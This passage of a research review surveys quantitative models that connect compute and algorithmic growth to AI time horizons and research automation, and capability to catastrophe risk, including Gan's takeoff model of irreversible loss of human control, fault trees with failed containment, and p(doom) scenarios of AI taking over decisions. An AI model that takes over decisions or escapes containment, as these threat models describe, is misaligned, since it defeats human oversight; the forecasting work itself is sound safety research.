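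The review is critical of the state of the work. Too few forecasts have come due to check the forecasters' accuracy, tests of AI systems lose their value within a couple of years, and the most influential models have not been independently validated. The review is a synthesis with no new data, and language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. Still, its main recommendation does not depend on any particular forecast. It recommends that planners use forecasts to construct scenarios instead of preparing for one best estimate, much as defence ministries prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

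Sarma and colleagues also want planners to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. On the OECD's slowing path, for example, the software horizon reaches only 48 hours by mid-2030. If AI systems were completing projects of two working weeks (80 hours) at least half the time before then, planners could set aside both the stalling and the slowing path, at least for software.

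## Models that turn compute and algorithms into capability

The risk from growth in effective compute depends on the capabilities it produces. An 81-fold increase could bring AI systems that work alone for weeks or only slightly better versions of today's systems, and the two would pose very different dangers.

Nobody knows how much a given increase in effective compute raises capability, and Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, AI would gain one step in capability a year if each step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, or grow tenfold in capability every year if capability is proportional to effective compute.

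Some of this difference comes from the choice of scale. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points, so progress looks steady. Over the same years, the time horizons that METR measures have grown exponentially. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. This scale is useful for studying risk because hours of work mean something outside AI research.

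### From compute growth to horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. It starts from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute developers used for training and experiments grew at a roughly constant rate.

Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* training compute and *A* the efficiency of algorithms, so that *AC* is effective compute. Let *E* be experimental compute (not effective compute), which a developer spends on trying out new methods. The model has two equations:

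$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

In the first, the horizon is a function *F* of effective compute alone. The second is a standard economic model of research from Charles Jones. The exponent *λ* measures how much additional experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

The rest of the derivation uses logarithmic growth rates, written *g*. If effective compute rises by 1 percent, the horizon rises by some percentage *ε*, called an elasticity. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of its two factors, so

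$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that *g_A* is proportional to *E^λ* / *A^β*. More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Algorithmic progress speeds up when *E^λ* grows faster than *A^β* and slows down when it grows more slowly, so the rate settles where the two grow equally fast, which means *β* times *g_A* equals *λ* times *g_E*. Whitfill and his co-authors calculate that most of this adjustment takes only months at compute's current growth rate.

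If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total research compute *R*, all three grow at the same rate, and

$$g_Y = \varepsilon \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. These rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate of 4× a year, for example, gives 2×, the square root of 4. In this model, slower compute growth slows the growth of both training runs and the number of experiments that produce better algorithms.

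Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at 0.454 and use 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, an estimate for OpenAI. Together these give a factor of 0.89. The horizon then doubles every seven months, as it did until 2025, if research compute grows 3.8× a year, and every fourteen months if it grows 1.95× a year.

The elasticity also gives a first capability estimate for the nine-cell grid. In the slowest cell, 81-fold growth in effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 7. In the fastest, 810,000-fold growth multiplies it by about 480. Starting from the 12 hours that the Government Office for Science reported for February 2026, the horizon after four years would be about 90 hours in the slowest cell and 5,800 hours, nearly three working years, in the fastest. A 10,000-fold difference in effective compute therefore produces a 65-fold difference in task length. Strictly, the model rules out some of the nine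 cells, because it ties algorithmic progress to compute.

### How good the evidence is

The proportional rule requires *ε* to stay constant, which happens only if *F* is a power law. In that case, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should show a straight line for models that use the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ greatly in size but were built with nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. The 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a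 single shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced its accuracy at predicting text. This raised the R² to 0.949.

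This is reasonable support for the rule, but it comes from only two families, and the researchers don't consider it decisive. The estimate of *ε* also has a problem that comes from Ho and colleagues' work. When Whitfill and colleagues used it to calculate the rate of algorithmic progress, they got 3.5× a year, close to the older estimates, but the 95 percent interval ran from about 2× to 37×.

The flattening could also be real. A version of the model in which *ε* falls as compute grows fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts longer delays from a slowdown. Under OpenAI's projected compute, a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives seven years late in this version, compared with two years in the main one.

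The most doubtful assumption is that experiments need only compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to the second equation and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The change is small, but this version adds only human labour. If AI systems do the research, the supply of labour grows with *A* itself, and the proportional rule no longer holds. They say their model excludes this possibility.

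### A slowdown in 2028, seen from 2026

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for higher reliability and longer tasks because AI reaches those levels later, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

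Time horizons have since grown faster than the model's seven-month trend. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The group's two lead forecasters lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

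Compute growth can hardly explain this acceleration. With the factor of 0.89, a doubling time of four months would require research compute to grow about 10× a year, but OpenAI's total computing power has grown about 4× a year. Either the factor has risen or something outside the model is speeding up progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, offered an explanation in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Since 2024, companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. They cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it uses most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run rate. If he is right, the proportional rule may still work over longer periods, but if AI systems are already speeding up the research, the rule leaves out part of the cause. The time-horizon data are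 not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The faster trend also changes the forecast. A one-month horizon, counted as 160 working hours, is 3.7 doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach it in spring 2027 if horizons double every four months, or in spring 2028 if they double every seven, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay to this milestone would mostly disappear, and the slowdown would instead delay horizons of many months or years.

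A horizon also depends heavily on which tasks testers choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 percent reliability, it forecasts horizons of hours or days on the same tasks. An analyst who says a danger begins at a one-month horizon has to specify the kind of task and the reliability, or the predicted date could be wrong by years.

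### Models with research feedback

In models with research feedback, AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Most of these models keep Jones's equation but change the inputs to research. The outcome depends on whether the supply of AI systems doing research grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that its research effort is proportional to *A*. Economists define the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Jones's equation, this is *λ*/*β*, where *λ* now applies to research effort. With compute fixed, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last if the returns are above 1. If they are below 1, each doubling takes longer, and progress eventually fades unless compute keeps growing.

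Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply returns below 1. They attribute about two thirds of research output to labour and one third to compute, so with compute fixed, the returns to labour are 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares past software progress with the growth in research effort behind it and argues that returns are probably high enough for acceleration. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reply in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that all such estimates rest on flawed data and models. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon because compute and the number of researchers have historically grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

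#### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built an early model of this loop in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He divided the problem into how much effective compute must grow and how fast it grows. His best guess was that going from AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them would require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. At the constant growth rates of the nine-cell grid, that increase would take between 2.7 and 8.4 years.

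*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions in Davidson's model, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute. As training runs grow, AI takes over more of the tasks in all three. The extra output pays for more chips, and the extra research makes chips and software more efficient, so effective compute grows faster in the next step. The output of the software research function replaces experimental compute in Jones's equation. The returns to research determine whether growth keeps accelerating, and the size of the gap largely determines how long the transition takes.

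Over many runs of Davidson's model with randomly drawn inputs, the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2045, and the median time for AI to go from 20 percent of that work to all of it was 3.6 years. Davidson's own settings gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations are unchanged, so the shift of about a decade comes entirely from the growth rates and starting values.

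#### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places the loop inside a model of the whole economy. The user sets quantities such as the returns to research, the cost of building chip capacity quickly and the effective compute needed to automate all work. The model produces paths for investment, compute, automation and economic output. For software, the research equation is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\varphi} I^{\lambda}$$

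where *I* is the money spent on software research and *θ* is a constant. This is Jones's equation again, with *φ* in the role of *β* and money in the role of experiments. If *φ* is positive, ideas become harder to find and constant spending brings slower and slower progress. If *φ* is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier, and progress accelerates even at constant spending. A further term, left out here, reduces growth as software approaches an assumed maximum efficiency, so no acceleration can last for ever.

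The feedback runs through the economy, as effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more chips and research. AI automates no additional work until effective compute reaches a threshold. Each tenfold increase after that automates an equal share of the work left at the threshold, until none remains. If the threshold is four orders of magnitude below full automation, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of that work. A larger gap makes automation more gradual. If AI work and human work are strong complements, the tasks that people still do limit the output of the whole economy.

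Compute growth is an output of GATE, so an analyst can't simply enter a growth rate of 2× a year, as she could with Whitfill and colleagues' model. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise consumption over time, and in the basic version this planner knows exactly what the investment will bring. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes an optional component for investor uncertainty, which can limit large early investments. To study a slowdown, the analyst has to build in a cause, such as slower hardware progress or higher costs of rapid expansion. With its median settings, GATE gives 2034 for human-level AI, according to the AI Futures Project.

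#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model concentrates on research inside one leading AI company. Its inputs include the company's compute and human staff over time, the present speed of progress and many judgements about how AI skills improve, 33 parameters in all by METR's count. In Whitfill and colleagues' notation, the central equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} \times T \times X$$

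Here *X* is the rate at which the company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and experimental compute, and *T* is research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments well. AI raises *X* by automating coding, and the automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. But faster coding helps less and less once the company runs short of experimental compute. AI also raises *T*, so the company gets more out of each experiment without using more compute.

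Research taste therefore determines whether growth is steady or explosive. The parameter *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. If *m* is greater than *β*, taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates without further compute or coding. In the December 2025 version with median parameters, progress would instead slow if taste alone were improving after AI had automated all research, with each doubling of research speed taking 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings became faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent each took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before.

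The model gives dates for several milestones, including the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters originally calculated the effective compute needed for this milestone from time horizons, which made its date depend heavily on a parameter that determines whether successive doublings of the horizon become easier. Nobody can measure this parameter well, and METR found that changing it could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049.

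In its latest version, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo puts it at 2× now, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and expects an Automated Coder to correspond to about 20×. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the first half of 2028. Methods based on revenue and on time horizons give similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for all the methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

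METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the basic loop with only eight parameters:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *C* is the company's compute, *L* is human labour, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and *α* and *ζ* are the returns to labour and compute. When AI does three quarters of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining quarter, which multiplies their labour by four. With *α* at about 0.2, the middle of METR's range, that speeds up research by only a third. At 99 percent automation, research is about 2.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

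The model's feedback is deliberately weak, because AI never automates the last tasks and research taste has no separate term. Even so, the median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, and in most simulations AI software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. In METR's sensitivity analysis, *β* and the speed at which capability turns into automation most affect the date of 99 percent automation. That analysis holds the path of compute fixed, so it does not show how much compute matters.

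### The same slowdown in different models

A simplified equation shows how strongly the effect of a compute slowdown depends on the feedback. Suppose that AI multiplies the research input by *A^m*, so that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E^λ* × *A^(m−β)*. When *m* is smaller than *β*, algorithmic progress settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta - m}\, g_E$$

This reduces to Whitfill and colleagues' result when *m* = 0. The table gives the yearly improvement in algorithms for illustrative values of *m*, using their value of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*.

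| Growth of experimental compute per year | No feedback (*m* = 0) | Moderate feedback (*m* = *β*/2) | Strong feedback (*m* greater than *β*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.7× | 14× | Accelerates |
| 2× | 1.9× | 3.7× | Accelerates |
| None | Fades towards zero | Fades towards zero | Accelerates |

Algorithms improve 3.7× a year if compute grows fast and there is no feedback, and also if compute grows slowly and feedback is moderate. Misjudging the feedback can therefore cause as large an error as misjudging whether compute growth will halve. If feedback is strong, slower compute growth can delay the acceleration but can't prevent it.

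Compute still matters in METR's model, even with feedback from automation to research. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the model reaches 99 percent automation in about 2033. If compute grows at half the assumed logarithmic rate from January 2026, while human labour follows its original path, it reaches that level in about 2040. The delay is long because most research growth in the model comes from compute and relatively little from automated labour.

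The result would be very different if compute stopped growing only after AI had automated all research. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, time horizons would stop growing. In the AI Futures Project's framework, research speed could keep doubling after that point. With a first doubling of six months (an invented figure), ten doublings would take 13 years if each took 20 percent longer than the last, as in the median case of December 2025, or 19 months if each took 0.7 times as long as the last.

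The August 2026 version makes such very fast cases less likely, because the AI Futures Project now simulates the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. The change also lets analysts use the model to estimate the effects of restricting compute. Restrictions have much more effect if they begin while the company still depends on human researchers. After that point, if feedback is strong, AI can keep accelerating its own research on the chips the company already has.

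## Models that turn capability into risk

To turn a forecast of AI capability, such as when systems will complete month-long tasks, into a forecast of harm, an analyst needs a rule that gives the probability of a catastrophe for each path capability might take. Nobody can fit this rule to past cases, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale these models deal with. Modellers therefore take their numbers from expert judgement or assume them.

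### Hazard rates

Many such models start from a hazard rate, written *λ*. This is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let *M* be the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time *t*. In a very short interval *dt*, *M* shrinks by the fraction *λ dt*, so

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -\lambda(t)\,M(t)$$

*M* starts at 1, and the solution is *M* = e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, or the hazard rate added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

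$$H = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

In the following invented case, the hazard rate stays at 0.01 for two months and then doubles every month.

| Month | Hazard rate | Cumulative hazard *H* | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 14.8% |
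| 6 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 27.4% |

The six monthly rates add up to 0.32, but the probability is only 27 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The gap is tiny when *H* is small and grows with *H*. A 75 percent probability corresponds to *H* = ln 4, or 1.386, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. At a constant rate of 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is 70 percent.

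### Gan's takeoff model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses hazard rates to connect compute growth with catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model covers a takeoff period that starts with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, here written *F*, rises from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at its end.

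The developer's compute *K* grows exponentially. A share *r* of it goes to capability research and a share *s* to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Capability then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \varphi(F)\,(rK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent *ε* measures how much additional compute speeds up research. At *ε* = 0.5, four times the compute doubles the speed. The function *φ(F)* is the productivity of research done with models of capability *F*. It rises with *F*, which is how research feedback enters the model.

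Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, and does so faster when *s* is larger, though with diminishing returns. Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right] e^{-S}$$

Every addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard, and the protection carries over to all later, stronger models.

The two terms in the brackets represent different dangers, a distinction Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, *h(F)*, is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The second is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties are unknown. Its total over the period depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A pause in capability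 growth therefore stops the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues.

### Where the numbers come from

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same equations to two rival countries and labels each input as a target, an assumption or a fitted value. The takeoff model's inputs divide as follows.

| Origin | Values |
|---|---|
| Judgements of the AI Futures Project | 18 months for the takeoff period at full speed; 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed; 40% under a safety-case regime |
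| Gan's assumptions | Compute doubles every six months; *ε* = 0.5; research is ten times as fast at the end of the period for the same compute; 50% of compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety research; half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard; three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range |
| Values fitted to the judgements | Overall speed of research, to give 18 months; scale of the hazard, to give 75%; yield of safety research, to give 40% |

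With these values, compute grows eightfold in 18 months and research speed grows 28-fold. Capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to reach the end, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month.

The least well-supported number is how much safety research reduces risk. Under a safety-case regime, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan models this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues but compute does not grow. To bring the probability down to 40 percent, that year of research has to cut all later hazards to 36 percent of their previous level. The cumulative hazard then falls from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018. Each month of research would have to cut every later hazard by 8.3 percent. Nobody has observed that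 rate. It follows from two judgements about probability and an assumption that a pause adequately represents the regime.

Suppose development took twice as long at every level of capability. If the additional time produced no safety knowledge, the state hazard would double, the step hazard would stay the same, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 88 percent. If safety research continued at the fitted rate, the probability would instead fall to about 43 percent.

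Under the same equations, if compute doubled every year instead of every six months and nothing else changed, the takeoff period would last about 22.5 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 71 percent instead of 75. Slower growth gives safety research more time, but it also keeps each AI model in use longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. This result assumes, as Gan does, that safety learning depends on its share of compute and not on the amount, so slower compute growth doesn't slow it down. Gan's model also starts at the Automated Coder, a milestone that slower compute growth would probably delay, leaving more years for safety research beforehand.

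Gan writes that the numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's example and "are not estimates". Other sources cited in the paper give much lower probabilities. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The baseline model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

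### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use a simpler link between capability and risk in their safety frameworks. They test a model for a dangerous capability, and a result above some threshold triggers a set of safeguards. This amounts to a step function, with low risk below the threshold and high risk above it.

A step function is realistic when an attack needs several skills and AI lacks just one of them, but it treats similar scenarios very differently. If the threshold is 4.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute growth, three of the nine cells in the example are above it. The cell with slow compute growth and fast algorithmic progress, at 4.3, counts as safe, while the one with fast compute growth and moderate algorithmic progress, at 4.7, counts as dangerous. Few analysts would claim to know the threshold that precisely.

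In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that a company that measures capability but not risk cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. They add that tests of single capabilities leave out the attackers, their targets and the ways capabilities combine.

### From benchmark scores to harm

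To replace the threshold, Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks. These range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected loss per year is a product of four factors:

$$\text{loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

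The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. An attacker may have to get into a network, run malicious code, gain higher privileges and then encrypt the files. Small improvements therefore multiply. If AI raised each of the four factors by half (an invented figure), the expected loss would be about five times as large.

Connecting these factors to a test score is the difficult part. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), no existing cybersecurity benchmark maps its scores to concrete threats, such as the ability to carry out a ransomware attack without human help. The paper relies on expert judgment to make the connection, as the American nuclear regulator does when estimating the risks of power plants.

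Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which contains hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which contains real vulnerabilities. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and then to estimate each factor in a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert gave a best guess, a range and a degree of confidence, discussed the results with the others, and then answered again. One attack model required 50 such estimates from every expert, so for the other eight attack models the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts. The researchers then drew values at random from the stated ranges to get a distribution of losses.

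In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss compared with having no AI. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it considerably further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. In the ransomware model, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the language model's. The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts' estimates of quantities spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, so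 the numbers are least reliable for the future systems that matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They publish the figures so that experts can see which factor they disagree about, which is hard with a single overall probability.

### Forecasts that depend on a capability

Researchers can also ask forecasters directly how likely a harm would be if AI reached a stated capability, without modeling the steps in between. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave it a 0.3 percent annual chance. That median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a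 test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Forecasts of this kind can also include policies. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Anyone who accepts both the 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent figures can give the capability at most a 20 percent chance of arriving in time, since 20 percent of 1.5 percent already accounts for the full 0.3 percent. Group medians need not be consistent in this way, but most participants did expect AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

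Forecasts should then have moved towards 1.5 percent, but those of a later panel did not. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about much the same harm in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3 percent. The panels differed, and the definition of harm now also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that people's answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what they will believe once the condition comes true.

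The later survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025 that equalled top virologists on a test. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the group with models to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, or about five and four people if the groups were the same size. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it showed no sign of the large benefit that forecasters expected.

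After the results, the median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent among those who answered both surveys. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if the trial were repeated with newer models and came out differently. The median was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. These three points form a risk function that is close to a straight line, with no sign of a threshold. To use it in a grid of growth rates, an analyst would still have to estimate how success in the laboratory rises with effective compute.

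### The economics of extinction

The chain of events that would lead to human extinction has no historical record. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew it as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. The catastrophe requires six conditions, including that someone builds an AI able to improve itself, that containment fails, and that attempts to make its goals safe fail. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them highly uncertain. This was prudent because the result depends heavily on the estimates. If each condition has a 90 percent chance given the others, the catastrophe has a 53 percent chance, but this falls to 1.6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance.

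Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a shorter tree and do attach numbers. Let *p*₁ be the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p*₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, *p*₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare, and *p*₄ that well-chosen goals go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Doom requires the first two and at least one of the last two, so its probability is

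$$p_1 p_2 \left[1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\right]$$

Someone who sets all four probabilities to 0.5 gets 19 percent. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives a takeover only a 30 percent chance and sets *p*₃ to 0.3 and *p*₄ to 0.5, gets 20 percent. These two people would disagree about what to do even though their totals are nearly the same. Growiec and Prettner call these values illustrations. None of the four probabilities depends on how fast compute grows.

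The two economists ask how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth. They imagine a planner who weighs all future human welfare. The economy grows 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and between 5 and 40 percent after one, since machines then do all the work and output rises with the stock of computers and robots. These rates are for general-purpose hardware, which grows far more slowly than the training compute of frontier models. The table gives the greatest risk of immediate extinction at which the planner would still accept the takeover, and the earliest acceptable extinction date if extinction were certain to come later. Both figures assume a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The parameter *θ* measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

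| Growth after takeover | Tolerable extinction risk, *θ* = 1 | Tolerable extinction risk, *θ* = 1.5 | Earliest extinction, *θ* = 1 | Earliest extinction, *θ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 92 years | 228 years |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 68 years | 210 years |
| 20% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 50 years | 200 years |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 40% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 37 years | 194 years |

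At *θ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so very fast growth can justify very large risks. Above 1, welfare has an upper limit, and the planner accepts almost no risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is closer to most estimates of how individuals behave. (Their text gives the tolerable risk at 30 percent growth as 0.0028 percent, but their table gives 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.) At *θ* = 1.5, raising growth from 5 to 40 percent almost triples the tolerable risk. At 30 percent growth, lowering *θ* from 1.5 to 1 multiplies it by about 160. Uncertainty about *θ* therefore affects the tolerable risk far more than uncertainty about growth does.

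In another version, growth itself creates the danger, as side effects of a machine-run economy build up. The hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth makes it rise in a straight line. If consumption starts at the subsistence level, humanity's expected survival time is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

where *g* is the growth rate and *ε* here is the strength of the side effects. Quadrupling growth halves the time. With an invented *ε* of 0.001, it is 145 years at 7.5 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent.

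### A risk function for the nine cells

The nine-cell example needs a rule that readers can check with a calculator. Let *x* be the growth in effective compute over the four years, in orders of magnitude, and let the cumulative hazard for those years be

$$H = 0.002\,e^{x}$$

Each additional order of magnitude then multiplies the hazard by about 2.7. Both the function and its results are invented. They illustrate the methods and are not estimates of the risk from AI. In the central cell, *x* is 3.82, so *H* is 0.091 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.091), or 8.7 percent. The other cells follow in the same way:

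| Growth of training compute per year | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| *c* = 3 | 2.7% | 8.7% | 26.2% |
| *c* = 5 | 6.4% | 19.8% | 52.1% |

The average risk across the nine cells is about 15 percent, well above the central cell's 8.7 percent. The average of *x* is 3.88, which would give a risk of only 9.2 percent, so most of the gap comes from the curvature of the function. Going from the central cell to the slowest lowers the risk by 7 percentage points, while going to the fastest raises it by 43. The fastest cell contributes more than a third of the total, and without it the average would be 10 percent. Reporting only the risk at central growth rates therefore understates the average risk whenever the function curves upwards like this one. The 15 percent average is not a forecast, because it weights all nine cells equally.

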